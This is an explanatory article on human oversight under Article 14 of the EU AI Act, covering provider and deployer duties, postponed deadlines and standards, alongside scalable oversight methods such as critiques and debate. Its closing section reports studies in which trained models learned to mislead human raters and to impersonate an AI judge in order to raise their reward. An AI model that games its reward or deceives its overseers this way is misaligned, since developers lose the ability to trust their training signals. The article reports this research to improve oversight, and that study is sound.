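# Human oversight in Article 14 of the EU AI Act and scalable oversight in alignment research

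## What do "human oversight" and "scalable oversight" mean?

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Article 14, on human oversight, requires anyone who builds an AI system for certain sensitive uses to design it so that people can monitor it in use and override or stop it. Scalable oversight is a research problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI models to do what people want. The problem is how to train a model well on tasks where people have trouble telling a good answer from a bad one. Lawyers and researchers both worry that people will miss an AI system's mistakes, but the lawyers are concerned with the people who monitor the system in use, and the researchers with the people who judge its answers during training.

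A loan application can involve both human oversight and scalable oversight. Suppose a bank uses an AI system that reads an applicant's income and payment records and produces a low credit score. The loan officer sees in the file that all the late payments fall within two months the applicant spent in hospital, and approves the loan anyway. This is human oversight as Article 14 uses the term, because the officer judged the output wrong for this applicant and disregarded it.

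A year earlier, another company trained the large language model that the system runs on, partly by asking people to rate its answers. Some answers were long analyses of financial records, and the raters had perhaps fifteen minutes for each. They could not tell whether a fluent analysis had overlooked something on page 40. The model learns from rewards, so the company still had to assign one to every answer. It could reward whatever the raters liked, hire accountants, or give the raters an AI assistant to help them check. Scalable oversight, which does not involve the loan officer, is the study of how to make that choice well.

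### The Act's vocabulary

The Act regulates AI systems and AI models separately, although people may call either one "an AI". Article 3, in the European Commission's consolidated text, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. A model combined with an interface is usually a system, and the Commission counts the interface as a system component in its answers to common questions. In the loan example, the language model is a general-purpose AI model and the scoring product is an AI system.

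A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under their authority in a professional capacity. So the example has two providers, one of the model and one of the scoring product, and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a scoring system for its own use is both provider and deployer. The Act has no single word for the loan officer. Article 14 refers to natural persons "to whom human oversight is assigned", or "overseers" for short.

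Article 14 covers only high-risk AI systems, and Article 6 sets out two ways for a system to qualify. One is to be a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if the product must pass a third-party assessment before sale. The other is to have a use listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, asylum applications, emergency calls and, at point 5(b), evaluating people's creditworthiness (though not detecting financial fraud). The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance includes an example almost identical to the loan case, in which a numerical score based on payment behaviour and income supports a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. The system is high-risk even if a human at the bank makes the final decision, because the score only has to support that decision.

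There are exceptions for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. These exceptions do not apply to systems that profile individuals, as credit-scoring systems normally do.

Whether a system is high-risk therefore depends on its use, not on how capable it is. The law firm William Fry reads the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that the provider's stated purpose is the main test, and that a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is on the list. The Act has a separate concept for the most capable models, systemic risk, with its own set of duties.

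Article 14 will apply to credit-scoring systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, a postponement that the law firm McCann FitzGerald describes in *Essential Services Spotlight*. The postponement is part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The package also narrowed the definition of "safety component" in Article 3 and added definitions of company sizes, but it did not change the definitions above.

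### How ratings become a reward

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces from a given input. Training means adjusting those numbers. In the first and longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each prediction to make the right continuation more likely. The information that determines how the parameters change is called the training signal. In this stage, people don't need to provide it separately because the existing text already contains the next fragment.

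This produces a model that can continue almost any text. It does not produce one that reliably gives useful answers, and no existing text can show which of two new answers is better. Developers therefore ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the process usually runs like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices.
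2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of two points means A should win about 88% of the time.
3. The original model writes a great many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

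The last step uses a reward model because it needs far more scores than people could supply. But the reward model has learned only what raters preferred, and the formula has no term for whether an answer is true. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that because the reward model is fitted to human approval, a model in training can exploit any gap between what is good and what people rate as good. If raters tend to prefer a confident analysis with a hidden mistake to a hesitant one without mistakes, the reward model will learn to give confident answers higher scores, and the next round of training will produce more of them.

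Some rewards come from automatic checks instead of people's ratings. A computer can run a program against tests, for example, or check a mathematical proof. The difficulty arises with work that can't be checked this way. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that open-ended work by AI agents often lacks steps with verifiable answers.

With this in place, it is possible to state the two meanings more exactly.

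In Article 14, **human oversight** means that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system can monitor, interpret, override and stop it while it is in use. It is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

**Scalable oversight** is a family of methods for supervising a model, mainly during training, on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge unaided. The aim is to give developers a training signal they have reason to trust. In one well-known proposal, two AI models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.

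The consequences of a mistake differ too. If the loan officer wrongly accepts a score, the mistake harms one applicant but doesn't change the model's parameters. When raters wrongly approve a kind of answer, training builds the error into the parameters, and it affects every bank, hospital or ministry whose systems run on the model.

### From ethics guidelines to product law

The legal term "human oversight" started out in an ethics document. The European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018. The group published draft guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) list seven requirements, the first of which is "human agency and oversight". They mention three arrangements for oversight. Roughly, a person can take part in each decision ("human-in-the-loop"),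 supervise the system as it runs and step in when necessary ("human-on-the-loop"), or control whether and how anyone uses it ("human-in-command").

The guidelines were not binding. Developers who wanted to follow them could use a self-assessment checklist, which the group finished in July 2020.

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which would make human oversight a condition of selling high-risk AI systems. The proposal's *Explanatory Memorandum* lists oversight with data quality, documentation, transparency, accuracy and robustness as "strictly necessary" to deal with risks that other laws did not cover. High-risk systems would have to pass a conformity assessment, a check against these requirements, before they reached the market. The final Act kept this basic arrangement but replaced the term "users" with "deployers". Article 14's main requirement applies to the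 system's design because an assessor can examine the design before anyone has used the system, even though the overseeing happens later, at a deployer such as a bank.

Scholars who write about Article 14 mostly understand human oversight in the same way. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define it as supervision of a system by at least one natural person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. They exclude engineering decisions, although they allow that an overseer's influence may include adjusting parameters. In their view, oversight is effective only if the person has the power to make a difference, knows enough about the situation, controls their own actions, and has intentions that fit the role. For example, a loan officer lacks power if a manager reverses every override, and lacks knowledge if they see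 only a number, without the applicant's file.

The legal idea comes closest to the research in this requirement of knowledge. An overseer who cannot tell a bad output from a good one is in much the same position as the rater with fifteen minutes to check a long financial analysis. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar on human oversight, treats human oversight as one safety layer within a larger system of risk management, on the grounds that it cannot address every risk. Making the model itself more reliable would fall under a different layer.

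### From expensive feedback to tasks beyond human judgement

The term "scalable oversight" is a few years older than the proposal for the AI Act. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five practical problems that could lead to accidents with machine learning systems. One was scalable oversight, which the abstract calls "scalable supervision".

Their running example was a robot that cleans an office. Its designer wants it to maximise something like the satisfaction of a user who has spent a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody has a few hours for every training run, so the designer uses signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These signals mostly agree with the real goal, but where they don't, the robot learns the wrong behaviour, such as pushing dirt under the rug.

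The paper gives the most space to one solution, semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The robot sees its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but its performance on all of them counts. The goal is to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if every attempt had been graded, by working out which easily obtained signals predict the true reward and under what conditions. If the robot ignored the attempts where it couldn't see the reward, it would learn very slowly. It might discover that asking "is the room clean?" is a good substitute for a full inspection, and that checking for visible dirt takes even less effort and is still useful. As a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues suggested a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward shown on a random 10% of attempts.

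All this assumes that a correct evaluation exists and that somebody can pay for it. Amodei and colleagues describe problems in which the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, but lacks the time or money to do so often.

The same paper also uses the phrase "human oversight", in a sense close to that of Article 14. In a passage on robots that explore their surroundings, it discusses having a person check potentially unsafe actions beforehand, and notes that there may be too many actions to check, or that they may come too fast for anyone to judge. It describes this as running into the scalable oversight problem. Researchers therefore saw the connection between the two ideas well before the EU had a law on the subject.

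Over the following years, the emphasis moved from the resources that supervision requires to people's ability to supervise. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) still presents scalable oversight as a matter of limited resources for present systems, but argues that with far more capable ones it becomes a question of safety rather than "data efficiency or human effort", because people might no longer be able to tell whether the system was deceiving them. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined the problem in terms of AI systems that may be better than their human supervisors at most of what a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents this definition alongside the one from 2016. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* adds that people can give poor feedback on hard tasks even with perfect information and plenty of time. *Avoiding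 Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the problem as providing accurate training supervision on tasks too complex for people to verify directly.

This change matters because money solves only the older version of the problem. If an accountant could work out in a day which financial analysis is right, the developer can hire accountants or ration their time as the 2016 paper proposed. If no available expert could work it out, a developer who spends more gets only more ratings of the same doubtful quality. The older meaning is still in use, though. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) treats both the expense of frequent human evaluation and the prospect of systems that surpass human expertise as part of scalable oversight.

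Some of the research also covers oversight after training. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes handing much of the routine checking to a cheaper AI model, which acts as a judge during training and as a monitor once the system is in use. It acknowledges that such judges will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they check. Some papers have since used the term more broadly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the aim of scalable oversight research as having AI agents monitor other AI agents. *READY or Not* (2026) borrows the idea of supervision as a costly, budgeted resource and applies it to companies that deploy agents under human review. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025), a paper on AI governance, "scalable oversight" means a capacity for ethical judgement spread throughout society, which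 has little to do with training a model.

Because people use these terms loosely, they can easily read a law that requires human oversight as one that requires progress on scalable oversight. Whether the Act requires such progress depends on the legal duties it imposes. In the loan example, the Act will require the scoring system to let the loan officer reject a score. The question is whether it also obliges anyone, whether the bank, the maker of the scoring product or the company behind the language model, to do something about the answers that the raters could not check.

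## What does Article 14 require, of whom and from when?

Article 14 mainly governs how companies design products. In the loan example, the company that makes the scoring product must build it so that a loan officer can oversee it. Article 26 requires the bank to assign that job to someone able to do it. As of December 2026, neither duty applies yet.

### High-risk systems and the exemptions

Only some recruitment software is high-risk. Point 4(a) of Annex III lists systems intended to analyse and filter job applications or to evaluate candidates, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example.

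The exemption in Article 6(3), for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, is open to systems intended for one of four roles. In recruitment they might look like this:

- performing a narrow procedural task, such as converting all CVs into one file format
- improving the result of work a person has already finished, such as polishing a letter the recruiter has written
- detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as comparing this year's shortlists with last year's, as long as the system does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review
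- preparing for an assessment, such as translating CVs

A tool that ranks applicants doesn't qualify for an exemption because it profiles them, meaning it processes personal data to predict things like work performance. A provider who relies on an exemption must document its assessment before selling the system and must register the system. Under Article 6(4) in the European Commission's text, national authorities can request the assessment.

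The 2026 amendments made more changes to the rules for products, meaning systems that are high-risk because of Annex I. A system that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Annex I has two parts, and Article 14 applies directly only to the first, which includes medical devices, toys and lifts. The second includes cars, trains, aircraft and, since the amendments, machinery. For those products, the EU only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes more detailed rules for each sector. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows this. Even for the first part, a new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where the product's own safety law already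 gives at least equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply.

### What the provider must build

Article 14 describes a property that systems must have. Article 16(a) turns this into a duty by making providers responsible for their systems' compliance.

The basic requirement, in the first paragraph, is that the provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Testing a system thoroughly before sale is therefore not enough to comply. The article does not define "effectively".

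Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, both when the system is used as intended and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a provider might sell a tool for ranking job applications by priority, knowing that busy employers will probably use it to reject everyone below a certain rank.

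According to the same paragraph, oversight matters in particular where risks "persist despite the application of other requirements". One of those requirements is risk management under Article 9. The provider should first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot eliminate, and also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A provider who knows that its CV tool misreads foreign qualifications must therefore fix what it can and rely on recruiters only for the mistakes that remain.

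The third paragraph divides the work between the two companies. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. They can be of two kinds, and a provider may use either or both:

- measures that the provider builds into the system before sale, when this is technically feasible
- measures that the provider identifies before sale and that the deployer then carries out

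Either way, the provider has to work out the measures, so an employer who buys a CV tool should not have to invent a way of overseeing it.

The fourth paragraph is the most concrete. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
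- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- (c) interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available for this
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

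All five points describe what the overseer must be in a position to do. Under point (b), overseers must be able to remain aware that they may trust the system too much, which is a weaker requirement than resisting that tendency. Point (e) is easy to apply to a robot arm but needs some interpretation for software that produces scores or decisions. For a CV tool, a safe state might mean that no further rejections go out and every open application stays open.

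The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives the provider some freedom. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an analysis for In Principle by the Polish lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło, reads the two adjectives separately. "Proportionate" concerns the intensity of oversight. A system that poses small risks might need only periodic checks, while a highly autonomous one with serious effects might need constant monitoring. "Appropriate" concerns whether a measure suits the type of system. Wojdyło warns against using this word as an excuse to drop measures altogether. If a system is too fast for anyone to oversee, he thinks the provider should usually change the system, even if this makes it less efficient. This seems right as a reading of the article's purpose, though the wording leaves providers room to argue for less oversight.

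Recitals, the explanatory statements at the start of an EU law, guide its interpretation but do not create duties on their own. *Recital 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override, a system that responds to its human operator, and mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene". It qualifies these features with "where appropriate" or "as appropriate", so not every high-risk system needs them. The mechanisms are a useful addition to the five abilities because a recruiter who can override any of 3,000 scores also needs some way of knowing which ones to look at.

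### Two people for biometric identification

The fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, meaning systems that identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing data such as their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as face recognition at an office door.

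The two verifiers may work for different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. According to the recital, it could be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. Article 12(3) requires such systems to be able to record who the verifiers were.

The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because much of the use that people worry about is in these areas. The first four paragraphs of Article 14 still apply, so some human oversight is still required. For identification after the event rather than live, Article 26(10) also forbids law enforcement authorities to take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output.

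### What the deployer must do

Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions for use that describe the oversight measures, including technical ones that help deployers interpret the output. The instructions must also state the system's intended purpose, its expected level of accuracy and the known circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must include the system's performance for specific groups of people.

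Article 26 then requires the deployer to use the system in accordance with the instructions and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This corresponds closely to the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out, although the article does not mention the overseer's intentions. The list in European Commission's *Article 26* also includes these duties:

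- Deployers must monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority.
- They must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- If the system makes or assists decisions about people in an Annex III area, they must inform those people that they are subject to it.
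- Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on them at the workplace.

Banks can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law, but they must still assign suitable overseers.

No sentence in the Act directly requires deployers to oversee their high-risk systems, which *In Principle* treats as a serious drafting defect. Read literally, Article 26(2) might mean only that deployers who choose to have oversight must assign it to suitable people. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, but this doesn't entirely close the gap, because a careless provider might leave the oversight measures out of them.

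Wojdyło nevertheless concludes that oversight is compulsory. The instructions must contain oversight measures, so a deployer who follows proper instructions has to carry them out. Article 27 also requires some deployers, when assessing the system's impact on fundamental rights, to describe how they implement those measures, which would make little sense if oversight were optional. Finally, the recitals treat oversight as necessary for dealing with the risks. The first argument is enough by itself when the instructions are adequate. Otherwise, the case against the deployer depends on a purposive reading of Article 26(2), and a court might have to settle it.

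A company can also be both provider and deployer. Under Article 25(1), a company other than the original provider can become the provider of a system, so an employer that turns a general chatbot into a CV-screening system may have the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

A compliance guide at agentliability-eu.pages.dev puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 26 at €15 million or, for large companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The same limits apply to providers whose systems don't meet Article 14. National market surveillance authorities can also order a dangerous system off the market if it does not comply with the Act.

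### Approving every output and being able to intervene

Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to reject an output "in any particular situation". Apart from the rule on biometric identification, the article doesn't require anyone to approve each output, although people often describe it as requiring a "human in the loop".

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define "in the loop" and "on the loop" by what happens if the person does nothing. A human is in the loop, in a constitutive role, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without them. A human is on the loop, in a corrective role, if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them.

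The change can look small on an older scale of automation levels. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it does so unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. So if the human is away, the computer does nothing at level five but goes ahead at level six.

Baum and Laux argue that oversight is a corrective role with additional conditions. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor consciously and to intervene if necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks. A person who clicks "approve" on every decision without thinking is in the loop, since no decision takes effect without the click, but is not overseeing anything. Someone who watches a process carefully and rarely intervenes may be doing the job well even though they didn't cause the good outputs, because they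 would have prevented a bad one.

The taxonomy is meant to be general, not to interpret the Act, and it doesn't fit Article 14 perfectly. The two-person rule in Article 14(5) is a compulsory approval step, yet it appears in an article on human oversight. If anything, this supports the conclusion about the other systems, since the legislators evidently knew how to require approval where they wanted it.

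Oversight is also complicated when a system only makes recommendations, as many high-risk systems do. For example, a loan officer who uses a score to decide on an application is part of the decision process, but is also the obvious person to notice when the score is wrong. Baum and Laux accept that one person can have both roles but think this creates conflicts, because someone who has to keep the process going may lose the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest having an independent person review overall patterns, or designing the system to flag where the decision-maker's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

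It also matters when the overseer can intervene. Baum and Laux distinguish three cases, and only in the first can the overseer change the decision at hand:

- The overseer can intervene before a particular decision takes effect.
- The overseer reviews decisions afterwards, for instance in a weekly audit, and corrects how the system will behave in future.
- The overseer sets limits in advance on what the system may do, and revises them in the light of experience.

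According to In Principle, whether a weekly audit is enough for Article 14 depends on whether the output is reversible. Wojdyło thinks that point (e), on the ability to stop or correct the system, might not require anyone to follow individual cases. If point (d), on rejecting outputs, meant that every output must be reversible, it would effectively ban some high-risk systems, including ones in critical infrastructure, so he reads it as allowing two options. If people can reverse an output, they may review it afterwards, perhaps only when someone complains, though he also recommends regular checks of other cases. If they cannot reverse it, someone must be able to look at each case beforehand and decide not to use the system.

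His example is a system that watches several thousand students during an exam and automatically removes those it classifies as cheating. A removed student can't sit the exam again, so an overseer would need enough time to examine each case before the removal. In practice, this is very close to approving every removal. Wojdyło presents his conclusions as only one possible reading of the Act, and he admits that such prior review may be very difficult for systems that run critical infrastructure. But the example shows that occasional checks are not always enough, even though there is no general duty to approve each decision.

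Other laws may still require a person to take part in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Baum and Laux note that it is widely read as requiring a human in the loop, and that in *SCHUFA* the EU's Court of Justice held that even producing a credit score can be an automated decision. A system can therefore satisfy Article 14 while its deployer breaks the GDPR. It is also possible to comply with the GDPR but fail Article 14, if an employee approves every decision but has no real means of judging them.

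### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a logistics company receives 3,000 applications for 40 warehouse supervisor jobs. It buys a tool that ranks the applications, sends the top 300 to recruiters and rejects the rest by email. The tool is high-risk because it filters applications and profiles the applicants.

The provider has designed the tool so that recruiters can oversee it. They can open any application, including a rejected one, see which job requirements the tool marked as met, and move anyone back onto the shortlist. The tool holds rejection emails for three days, and recruiters can hold them for longer with a pause button. Every day it shows recruiters a random sample of the applications it is going to reject, and warns them if the rejection rate has changed sharply. According to the instructions, the tool is less accurate for scanned documents and foreign qualifications, and a recruiter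 should read the whole daily sample.

The company assigns two recruiters, trains them on the tool and its weaknesses, and gives them an hour a day for this work. They may restore any applicant without asking a manager. The company also keeps the logs and tells applicants that it uses the tool.

In the second week, one of the recruiters notices that the tool has treated four experienced supervisors in the sample as unqualified because it did not recognise their Polish forklift certificates. She restores their applications, pauses the emails, searches the rejected applications for similar cases and finds 31 more. The company suspends its use of the tool and informs the provider and the national authority, because the tool may be discriminating against applicants from other countries.

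No one individually approved the rejections in this example, and on the readings above Article 14 did not require it. But the three-day wait matters because the company can no longer fully undo a wrongful rejection once it has filled all 40 jobs. Because the tool rejects people automatically, the company would still have to check its position under the GDPR.

The same tool could fall short in several ways, some of them the provider's responsibility and some the employer's:

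| What goes wrong | Relevant provision | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters can see only the shortlist, so they cannot find or restore a rejected applicant | Article 14(4)(d) | Provider |
| The screen shows a score of 61 and nothing to explain it | Articles 13 and 14(4)(c) | Provider |
| Nobody can stop the emails once the tool has started sending them | Article 14(4)(e) | Provider |
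| The instructions do not mention the daily sample or any other oversight measure | Article 13(3)(d) | Provider |
| The company does not read the sample, although the instructions require it | Article 26(1) | Employer |
| A recruiter needs a manager's permission to restore anyone | Article 26(2), on authority | Employer |
| One recruiter has ten minutes a day for the whole task | Article 26(2), on support | Employer |

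The hardest case to classify is one where the tool has all the required functions and the recruiters have been trained, but they scroll through the sample every morning without really reading it. An inspector with a checklist would find nothing wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes this as a central difficulty in enforcing such rules. Checklists are simple but may not show whether oversight works. Testing how people oversee systems would be more informative, but it takes a lot of resources because settings vary so much. An inspector could, for example, place some wrongly rejected applications in the sample and see how many the recruiters catch. Article 14 doesn't specify what share would be enough.

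### When the duties start

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed Article 14 for both types of high-risk system:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duties in Articles 13 and 26 follow the same timetable. A company that sells or uses a CV-screening tool in December 2026 therefore cannot yet breach any of them, although other laws, such as the GDPR, already apply.

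The amendments didn't change the wording of Article 14. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes in the whole package "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. That is a fair description of their effect on Article 14, but gaining time was part of the purpose. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, one official reason for the postponement was that the technical standards companies need were not ready.

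Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. If the logistics company's tool reaches the market in November 2027 and its design stays much the same, Article 14 may never apply to it. The employer's duties under Article 26 would not apply either, because Article 111(2) covers everyone in the supply chain, including deployers.

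Recital 177 treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as an unplanned change that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Replacing the language model inside a CV tool might well qualify. Software providers update their products often, so fewer old systems may stay exempt than one might expect from the rule. But the exemption also gives providers a reason to release products before the deadline and then avoid major changes.

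Two groups of older systems do have a compliance deadline. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design doesn't change. This rule would cover a city council that uses the CV tool, but not the logistics company. Systems in the EU's large databases for borders, visas and policing have until 31 December 2030 if they were in place before 2 August 2027. These dates are in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text.

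### The standard and the guidelines

Article 14 contains no figures or test methods. Those are supposed to come from a harmonised standard, a technical document that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. The Commission's request includes human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. If the EU publishes a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Providers may comply another way, but they must then show that it is good enough.

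In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards for the Act by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, but they missed both dates. By 21 October 2026 one standard, on quality management, had come out, and the European Parliament listed the others as still in development.

Older articles often call the human oversight standard prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), which used to be correct. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, a page from the Serbian standards institute, describes an earlier draft that covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. CEN and CENELEC have since split that draft into parts. The version of Part 1 that went out for comment, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging.

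Human oversight is now in Part 3, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and accepted public comments until 7 October. The draft's table of contents sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. This suggests that its drafters, too, don't expect a person to approve every output. Other sections cover how quickly an overseer has to react, what to do when people cannot technically intervene in real time, and limits on the risk that a provider may leave to deployers. There are also separate functional requirements for each of the verbs in Article 14(4)(d), "disregard", "override" and "reverse".

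One section covers testing for automation bias. Such testing would go further than Article 14(4)(b), which mentions only awareness, and might partly answer Langer and colleagues' concern about checklists. How far it does so will depend on whether the final standard requires tests with real users.

CEN and CENELEC announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that they could speed up the last steps by skipping the usual formal vote on AI standards if the public enquiry has a positive outcome. They would then deal with the comments in the next version, starting work on it immediately after publishing the first. This would help providers who need a text before December 2027, but some may design their products around a first edition with known problems.

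The Commission is also writing guidelines on high-risk systems. Article 6(5) gave it until 2 February 2026 to issue them, but its consultation on a draft ended only on 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out that the guidelines cover only classification. They will therefore help a provider decide whether its CV tool is high-risk, but won't explain how to make it comply with Article 14. They are also not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

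## How does scalable oversight work, and how well?

The raters in the loan example could not judge a long financial analysis in the time they had. Researchers have proposed several ways to give such raters better information, or to train a good model despite poor ratings. Some of these methods work in experiments, but nearly all of those experiments use questions with known answers. There is little public evidence that developers use the more elaborate methods to train their leading models.

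### Rewarding answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that, under fairly ordinary conditions, training on human approval can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, using rewards that came from human judgements or imitated them. They gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program, and compared these verdicts with the known correct ones.

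After training, people approved the output more often, although it was hardly more often correct. They also made more mistakes in judging it:

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
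| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The story questions had only two possible answers, so the first row shows that people ended up doing worse than chance. Neither model had been asked to mislead anyone, but the story model had learned to pick out or invent evidence for wrong answers, and the programming model wrote code that passed the simple tests people tended to try and failed others.

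The programming reward was artificial, since programs received it for passing the two simplest available tests. Both models were also tiny by current standards, so these percentages are a poor guide to how large the problem is today.

Developers now also use AI models as raters, because human ratings are slow and expensive. But a model can learn to fool an AI rater, just as it can a human one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The model began to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026)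 describes an experiment with smaller models in which, during one stretch of training, an AI judge accepted 97% of the wrong answers that broke off unfinished.

### Critiques and debate

One remedy is to have a second model look for mistakes. In the loan example, a critic model could compare the analysis with the financial records and point out that page 40 lists a loan the analysis leaves out. The rater can check that in a minute. The method relies on the assumption that checking a specific objection is easier than judging the whole answer.

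*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in earlier studies, AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but also described flaws that didn't exist. Larger models write better critiques, but their own answers are harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious that AI critics will keep up as models improve.

A rater who cannot tell a real flaw from an invented one needs to hear a reply to the critic. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, both sides argue in front of a judge:

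1. Two copies of a model take opposite positions, for instance that the analysis is sound and that it is not.
2. They argue for a fixed number of rounds, and each can respond to what the other wrote in earlier rounds.
3. A judge who is less capable than the debaters, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. In training, the winner gets a reward at the loser's expense, so both learn to make arguments that convince the judge.

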